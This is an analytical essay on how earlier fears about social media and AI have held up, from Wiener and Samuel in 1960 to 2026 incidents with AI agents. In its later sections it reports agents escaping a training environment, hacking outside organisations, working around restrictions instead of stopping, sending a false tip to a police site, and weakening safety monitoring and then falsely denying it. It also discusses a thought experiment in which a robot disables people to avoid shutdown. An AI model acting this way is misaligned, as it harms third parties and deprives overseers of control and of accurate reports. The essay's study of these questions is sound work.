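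A study of 408 adolescents in the *BMJ* found much the same, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, and others borrowed one from friends or family. The regulator found no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, although critics had feared that children would move to other services, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

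The early results support Odgers, who predicted that age limits were unlikely to work in practice. But they are almost no evidence on whether social media is harmful. If 4.4% of children left and leaving improves well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, average well-being would rise by about 0.004 standard deviations, far too little to detect. The government defends the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, which teenagers also evade, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Britain, Denmark, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are working on similar laws.

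### Which fears came true

The evidence partly supports the fear that social media makes young people unhappier on average. The study of Facebook at colleges and the largest experiments found a small harm, though mostly among adults and students, because researchers have run few such experiments on younger teenagers. The much larger claim that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression is unresolved. The timing fits in some rich countries, but trends in the rest of the world and the recent fall in teenage depression in America are harder to explain if social media is the main cause.

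The fear that social media seriously harms a minority of young people is justified for sexual approaches, blackmail and bullying, which victims can report without any statistics. It is partly justified for depression. Facebook did the most damage to students who were already most at risk, but nobody knows how many teenagers it has made ill or how to recognise them beforehand. Experts who cited the small average effect to reassure parents did not address their worry about what might happen to their own child.

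The suspicion that companies hid evidence was right about Meta, however the appeals turn out, because Meta kept the Project Mercury results to itself while publicly defending its products. Whether the other companies hid evidence is still unclear, since most of what the public knows about them comes from documents that lawyers chose for lawsuits.

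## What did AI researchers tell the public before 2023?

Before 2023, AI researchers who spoke about public fears mostly told people that machines would not get out of control, or at least not for decades. In the 1960s they usually argued that a computer can only carry out its programmer's instructions. By the 2010s they more often argued that dangerously capable machines were far off, or that machines would not want to dominate anyone. Some prominent researchers disagreed, starting with Norbert Wiener, who thought the public was too calm.

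### Wiener's warning

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on automation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. Many people, he wrote, dismissed the danger because they assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Like the experts who complained about fears of nuclear power, he thought the public misunderstood the technology, but he thought the misunderstanding made people less afraid.

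His main evidence was a program that played draughts (checkers) on an IBM computer. Such programs score each possible move by adding up features, such as the pieces gained or lost, each with its own weight. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, the draughts program could beat the man who wrote it. He had chosen the features and the learning method, but not the final weights.

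Wiener expected people to understand such machines eventually, but perhaps long after the machines had finished their work. If a factory's machines are set to make as many bottles as possible, he wrote, the owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from war games could win on points but lose the country if the rules reward something other than what the country wants. Wiener therefore advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started to make sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire".

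Neither example depends on a machine having desires. But Wiener also compared machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and wrote that as machines improved, their rule over people came "nearer and nearer", though he added that the brain would remain better than any machine at some level of thinking for a long time.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who lost to the draughts program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Anyone who disagreed, he argued,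 had to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion.

Samuel knew the program better than Wiener did, and his argument is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, but it does not address the bottle factory, where the machines do exactly what their programmer told them to. Wiener had made this point in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, where he wrote that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The two men largely agreed that a computer had no will of its own, which reassured Samuel but not Wiener.

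The phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in" also has two meanings. Samuel was right in the sense that everything the draughts program did followed from its instructions and the games it had played. But he lost to it, so he had not foreseen its moves. People who worry about losing control of a machine need to know whether its makers can foresee what it will do.

Samuel made one exception, for neural networks, which researchers had begun to build. These learn by changing the strength of connections between simple units modelled on brain cells. He accepted that nobody could predict exactly what such a network would do, and that this could make it dangerous. He saw no threat yet, because the largest networks of the time were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, but he wrote that people would have to look much more closely at the implications if practical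 ones appeared. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks.

Samuel's statements to a wider audience made the exception easy to miss. Samuel (1962) began *Artificial Intelligence* by assuring readers that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's guess that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

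Burck also estimated that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But by his own figures, the brain has 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, so copying it would cost roughly $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the cost would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of his estimate. The real obstacle, as Samuel had pointed out, was that nobody knew how to connect the cells.

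Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and described his later writings as an "almost paranoid obsession". He also thought Wiener would have been far more worried if he had foreseen how fast computers would improve. By then Samuel had left IBM for Stanford, so he was probably not just repeating his former employer's position.

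### A computer does only what it is told

IBM had a commercial reason to calm people down. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who had worked in insurance, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. The Computer History Museum uses it, among other books, to trace how writers presented computers to the public. Newspapers liked the image of a thinking machine too. The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin, who studied press coverage of early computers, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 1993 that journalists had helped create a myth of an "awesome thinking machine".

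IBM's sales executives worried that customers would refuse to buy machines that made them feel threatened. Pamela McCorduck writes in her history *Machines Who Think* that they responded with a sales campaign portraying the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from the Taiwanese university NCCU, quotes her account. The idea that a machine can do only what people tell it to, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, became a slogan. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline assuring readers that IBM's experts saw no threat in "electronic brains".

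Shareholders had also complained to IBM's president about spending money on games. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, confirms that IBM's interest in AI cooled and that an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

The slogan that computers do only what they are told was a fair description of a computer that calculated wages. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, traced it in *Why People Think Computers Can't* to the engineers who built the first computers for huge calculations and regarded them as mindless. He thought it no longer fit later computers. A writer in a 1977 anthology from the magazine *Creative Computing* called the belief that a computer "can do only what it is told to do" a myth that constrained people's thinking.

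Meanwhile, other AI researchers made promises that gave people reasons to worry. The economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by this when Burck wrote in 1964, but it took forty years. Minsky thought the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent machines might dominate. According to the history journal Technology's Stories, such promises contributed directly to the fear that automation would cause mass unemployment, which President Kennedy treated as a major domestic challenge. Burck dismissed this fear, predicting that the computer would be remembered for keeping the economy growing. Someone who read both the sales campaign and the researchers' forecasts could reasonably have concluded that the experts didn't agree.

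### Weizenbaum's dissent

Some of the critics Burck interviewed or read worried more about people than machines. The psychologist Ulric Neisser said that computers lacked human emotions and mixed motives, which did not matter in technical work but would matter a great deal if officials used them to make social, military or moral decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned in *Science* that a computer's neat answers would tempt people to avoid responsibility, and that military systems might react too fast for anyone to exercise judgement. Burck thought this case was one-sided and drawn "not from experience, but from supposition", but he accepted that it made a valid point.

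In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed when people who knew how simple it was confided in it anyway. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls seeing the same thing at Stanford in 1965, when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov tried a similar program called Doctor. When it asked about his family, Yershov, despite his expertise, began to describe his worries about his wife and children while graduate students looked on.

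*Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (Connolly, 2024) names Weizenbaum and Wiener as early critics from within computing. Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that people should never hand some decisions to a computer, however clever it becomes, because those decisions call for judgement that comes from living a human life. He also rejected the reassurance that a program does only what someone told it to. He argued that this meant little for the largest programs, because many programmers had worked on them over many years and nobody understood them as a whole any longer.

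John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. Some of his criticism was fair, because Weizenbaum's claim about what computers ought not to do is a moral view that no experiment could confirm. But Weizenbaum also claimed that programmers no longer understood the programs they had made, a factual claim they could check against their own work.

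### Overpopulation on Mars

The fear of losing control of AI returned to the headlines in 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

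In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to fears about AI. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng accepted that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he argued that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet and that worrying about it distracted people from the jobs AI might take.

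In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had some grounds for this, because researchers then had no system remotely like the one Bostrom described to experiment on. But Mars would fill up slowly and in full view, so its residents would have decades to respond. Ng's comparison assumed that people would also have time to respond to AI, although Wiener had warned that with a fast machine they might find out too late.

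In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that lobbies for innovation and receives money from technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists" who had warned of an AI catastrophe. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and Hawking, though he said that neither was personally a Luddite. He argued that their warnings could slow down a technology that would raise productivity and wages. That is a reason to be careful about spreading false alarms, but it isn't evidence that these warnings were false.

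### Too far off to worry about

Two official or semi-official reports that year were more careful. In September 2016 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every few years, published its first report. The panel of 17, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to soon. The panel expected AI to disrupt jobs. It also worried that approaching AI mainly with fear might drive the work underground and hold back research on making it safe.

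The words "imminent" and "soon" limited the claim to the near future, and the panel looked ahead only to 2030. A newspaper reader could easily have missed that limit.

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* followed on 12 October. Its committee of officials agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI (able to match people across the full range of mental tasks) was at least decades away. Many AI developers have since given much shorter forecasts. The committee concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and pay for long-term research.

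This was the best hedged of the dismissals, since the officials said what they would do if they were wrong and asked companies to tell the government when important milestones were close. But their argument depended on the forecast, because if general AI might arrive much sooner, the best policies for the two cases might no longer be the same.

### Counting the experts

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 senior researchers, all fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

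Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He quoted one fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger". Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions overlooked the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent.

The survey did not support the headline. Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and three-quarters of them expected it eventually. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this objection in the same magazine on 2 November. They pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and that a distant danger can still be worth preparing for. They also cited a survey of leading AI researchers, more than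 half of whom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

They also explained that the risk came from giving the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than its makers, a problem that Wiener had stated in 1960 and researchers had still not solved. Both surveys covered only researchers who chose to answer, so neither side had good evidence of what the whole profession thought.

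### No wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator", published on *Scientific American*'s website on 26 September 2019. They argued that people seek power because they evolved as social animals who had to compete to survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve that way, so they would have no such urge. Intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate, they wrote, "any more than horns do". They accepted that people might use AI as a weapon and that it could disrupt the economy, and thought these dangers deserved more attention.

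This argument was less hedged about the future than the two 2016 reports, because it applied to machines of any ability. It is a good answer to the idea that a clever machine would naturally want to rule, but Bostrom and Russell feared something else, as Russell explained in an online discussion of the essay.

Russell asked his opponents to imagine a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It earns one point for succeeding, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves that person alone and 1 point if it can disable them and be certain of success, so it disables them. It does this because it can't fetch the coffee when it is switched off, not out of hatred or a survival instinct.

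LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. A penalty of ten points for harming a person would solve the coffee problem, since the robot would then expect −9 points for attacking someone. The fix works for harms that the designers think of in advance, but Russell, like Wiener, was worried about the ones they would miss.

### What the public said

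Experts had been discussing the public's fears with little information about what those fears were. In *Scary Robots*, presented in January 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the British population. Respondents rated how concerned or excited each of four hopes and four fears about AI made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

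| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 13% | 29% |
| Let people live forever | 21% | 25% |
| Become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% |
| Strengthen the military | 34% | 17% |
| Make people more machine than human | 38% | 8% |
| Become more powerful than people | 45% | 7% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 51% | 8% |
| Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 51% | 8% |

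Six of the eight stories caused more concern than excitement, including two that the researchers had meant as hopes. The researchers went too far in concluding that a majority saw downsides even in the hopeful stories, because only 30% were concerned about the story of the perfect friend and 34% about the one on the military. The average score for the perfect friend was 6, slightly on the excited side. The researchers acknowledged that the story about jobs mixed unemployment with loneliness, so the results don't show which worried people more.

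The survey partly supports experts who thought the public was confused. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 25% of those who answered mentioned robots. But 42% gave a plausible description, which was more than Cave and colleagues had expected. They also quoted a House of Lords committee, which complained in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and the AI researcher Margaret Boden, who partly blamed her own profession's overenthusiastic predictions.

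Arguments that robots would have no wish to dominate could not have answered all of the respondents' worries. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks", and another that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". Others said that politicians, businesses and scientists never listened to people like them. These comments came only from people who already felt powerless, so they cannot show how common each complaint was among the public. But a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive does not disprove these judgements about companies and governments.

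## How have the early assurances about AI held up?

Most of the early assurances have held up badly. AI has improved much faster than researchers expected when they called human-level machines a distant prospect. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser) had broken into other organisations' computers. But several popular fears have also proved wrong, and nobody can yet tell whether AI could wipe out humanity.

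### "At least decades away"

The American public expected general AI much sooner than the White House committee, which said in 2016 that it was at least decades away. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults how likely machines were to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report on the survey, combines the answers into a single forecast of a 50% chance by 2026.

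Researchers gave much later dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the equivalent date was 2060. They also resurveyed 49 people from the first survey, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could shift that far by chance.

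In a 2022 survey, AI researchers still gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. ChatGPT came out that November, and by October 2023 the date had moved up to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 |
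| 2018 | 2,000 American adults | 2026 |
| 2019 | 296 researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 |

The researchers' dates are less reliable than they look, probably because many of them had no worked-out forecast. In 2023 Grace's team asked some people to name the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance, and others to give its probability by certain years. The first group put it 17 years away and the second group 34. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 2019 survey set a lower bar than the 2016 one, since machines had to beat only the median worker at 90% of tasks, yet researchers gave almost the same date.

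The public gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by 2026. That date looks too early, because at the end of 2026 machines still can't do this. But the forecast also implied a 50% chance of a later date, so it wasn't unreasonable.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time, called the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold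 in a year, to tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks.

A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, and models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

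Even specialists who expected rapid progress have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR, where she now works, estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, although it had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her forecast, but it used harder tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

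In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

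Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but he also lists what he got wrong. His results give little reason to think the public had special insight. The people who said in 2018 that they expected human-level AI by 2026 later underestimated how quickly models would improve.

The committee's forecast of "at least decades" can't be judged wrong until the 2030s. But it was the main reason for telling people not to worry, and researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in one year. The fear that human-level AI was nearer than experts said has been partly borne out.

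### "It does only what it is told"

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that groups of its agents had escaped from a training environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic soon reported that its own agents had hacked into outside organisations. UW News' *Q&A* (2026) describes both cases as background to interviews with five University of Washington AI researchers. In June an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. The trade magazine Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

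On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic said the overall impact was minimal, and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

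Later that month OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents kept working on a task when they should have stopped. But the company admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

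By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The reported damage is small, but most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, sometimes months after the event. The number of cases is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

Arthur Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in" still holds in a narrow sense, because the agents' conduct came from their training, their instructions and the access people had given them. But people who heard that computers do only what they are told would not have expected a computer to break into another company's systems. The science writer Philip Ball notes in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the OpenAI model did so against its engineers' instructions.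 Samuel made an exception for neural networks, which covers these agents. Machines have acted against their makers' wishes, as people feared, but have not caused the great damage people imagined.

### "No wish to dominate"

The incidents of 2026 don't contradict Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's argument that machines would have no drive to dominate people. According to published accounts, the agents were working on tasks that people had set, and nobody has reported one that gathered power for its own sake.

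But Stuart Russell's hypothetical coffee robot had no such drive either when it disabled people to finish its errand. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task does the same on a much smaller scale. LeCun had also trusted designers to build in safeguards. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites.

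A single incident can't show whether an agent has a lasting goal. The agent might just have a habit of persisting because its training rewarded finished tasks. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to watch the same agent in many settings. An agent with only a habit should misbehave mainly when something blocks its task, and better training or tighter permissions should fix this. An agent with a lasting goal should pursue it across unrelated tasks, and perhaps behave better when it detects that someone is watching.

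The University of Washington computer scientist Noah Smith points to Anthropic's own analysis, which found that the alarming behaviour depended heavily on the tools and access the model had. That fits a habit better than a goal, though a machine with a goal would also use whatever tools it had. The false denial is more troubling, because it did not help finish a task. Language models often describe their own actions wrongly, so it may have been an error rather than a lie, but either would mislead the person checking on the agent.

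It is still an open question whether machines will ever want power, because agents this capable have existed only briefly. The more modest fear, that machines would get past people's controls without wanting power, has partly come true.

### "A distraction from real harms"

Andrew Ng's complaint that talk of killer robots is a distraction still has supporters. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was "a smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems. Albergotti (2026), Semafor's technology editor, warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe such talk will miss economic and social risks.

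Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more overall.

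The distraction argument assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, and these experiments suggest they don't. Researchers don't seem to either. In Grace's 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, inequality and several other harms deserved substantial or extreme concern.

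Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading a few headlines. Parliaments and newspapers, unlike individual readers, have limited hours and pages, so years of talk about extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. The evidence does not support the claim that warnings distract the public from real harms, but whether they do so in politics is still an open question.

### The chatbots' secret language

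In the summer of 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented a secret language. The company's researchers had been training chatbots to bargain with each other over hats, balls and books. The training rewarded good deals but not proper English, so the chatbots drifted into bidding with repetitive strings of English words. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that adjusting an experiment is not the same as shutting it down.

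The evidence does not support the fear that the chatbots were conspiring. Most of the stories ignored a more interesting result in the researchers' paper. Without being programmed to, some of the chatbots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

### The deepfake elections

Before the 2024 elections, many experts, like the public, predicted large numbers of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The same month, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary.

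Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute then looked for AI fakes that had spread widely. They found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but no clear sign that any had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

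These counts miss fakes shared in private messages, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. Even so, the evidence does not support the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections.

### Jobs

Fears of mass unemployment are at least as old as the automation scare of the 1960s, which employment growth disproved. Experts have also been wrong about jobs. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

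Todd found no large effect of AI on employment or economic output by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. But AI may be reducing jobs for people starting their careers. Using the payroll records of millions of American workers, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring over the same period could explain part of this decline.

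The mass unemployment predicted in the 1960s did not happen. It is too early to judge today's prediction, because AI agents that can do a full day's skilled work are very new, and companies take time to reorganise around a technology.

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years working on the early training of models there and at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

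In the 1960s and again in the 2010s, prominent insiders reassured a worried public, but this time the insiders were alarmed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

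Some of this concern was already public. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They thought AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. A news report can't show how common each view is, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist.

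The public reacted more calmly than headlines might suggest. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### How likely is extinction?

Ball complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a figure Ball thought was "plucked out of thin air". Norman Rasmussen's team could at least base its estimate of reactor risk on the failure rates of pumps and valves, and critics could check each step. Nobody has comparable data for extinction by AI. Hubinger's figure expresses how worried he is, which can be worth knowing, but outsiders can't check it.

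Surveys of researchers have the same weakness on a larger scale. In the 2019 survey, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In 2023, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or more. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He doubted most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered the danger real.

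Whether AI could cause human extinction is still an open question. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that it won't, just as the early reactors' clean record was weak evidence that meltdowns were rare. But a fear isn't right just because nobody can disprove it, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger has persuaded critics such as Ball that there is a detailed route from today's incidents to human extinction.

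### AI risk or poor security?

The five University of Washington researchers disagreed about what the hacks by AI agents showed. Franziska Roesner, who works on computer security, found them somewhat alarming because companies were running complex connected systems "without much in the way of standard safeguards and auditing". She thought ordinary security failures were being sensationalised as AI risk. Smith said people had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but knew too little about the cage. Aylin Caliskan thought that anyone who gives an AI system tools to interact with other complex systems should expect unforeseen problems by default.

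Chirag Shah partly agreed with critics who accuse the big AI companies of creating a scare to hide the harm they already do. He also took the security threat seriously and feared that people might have no time to react. Shah's position is the most convincing because both explanations can be true. Bad security gave this model the opportunity, but an ordinary program with the same internet access would not have searched for a company to break into. Better security would have stopped this model, and it will have to keep improving as models get better at finding gaps.

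### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Ball suggests that alarm about AI might become a way to sell it, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Ryan Calo, a law professor and another of the Washington five, wondered whether OpenAI had announced its hack to show that its systems were just as scary as Anthropic's. Anthropic also had a stock market listing to consider in 2026.

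Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives tone down their fears for the press but express them in private. The Axios report is more consistent with this than with a sales campaign. Coxon gave up his job, and the disclosures have led the Australian government to criticize the companies. Ball, who thinks the extinction talk is harmful, doesn't believe it is purely cynical.

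The strongest reason to distrust the companies is that they control the evidence. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

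The evidence does not support the charge that the people who made the warnings were only marketing. Companies may still profit from the warnings, but that doesn't show whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from a true warning or a false reassurance.

### AI as a normal technology

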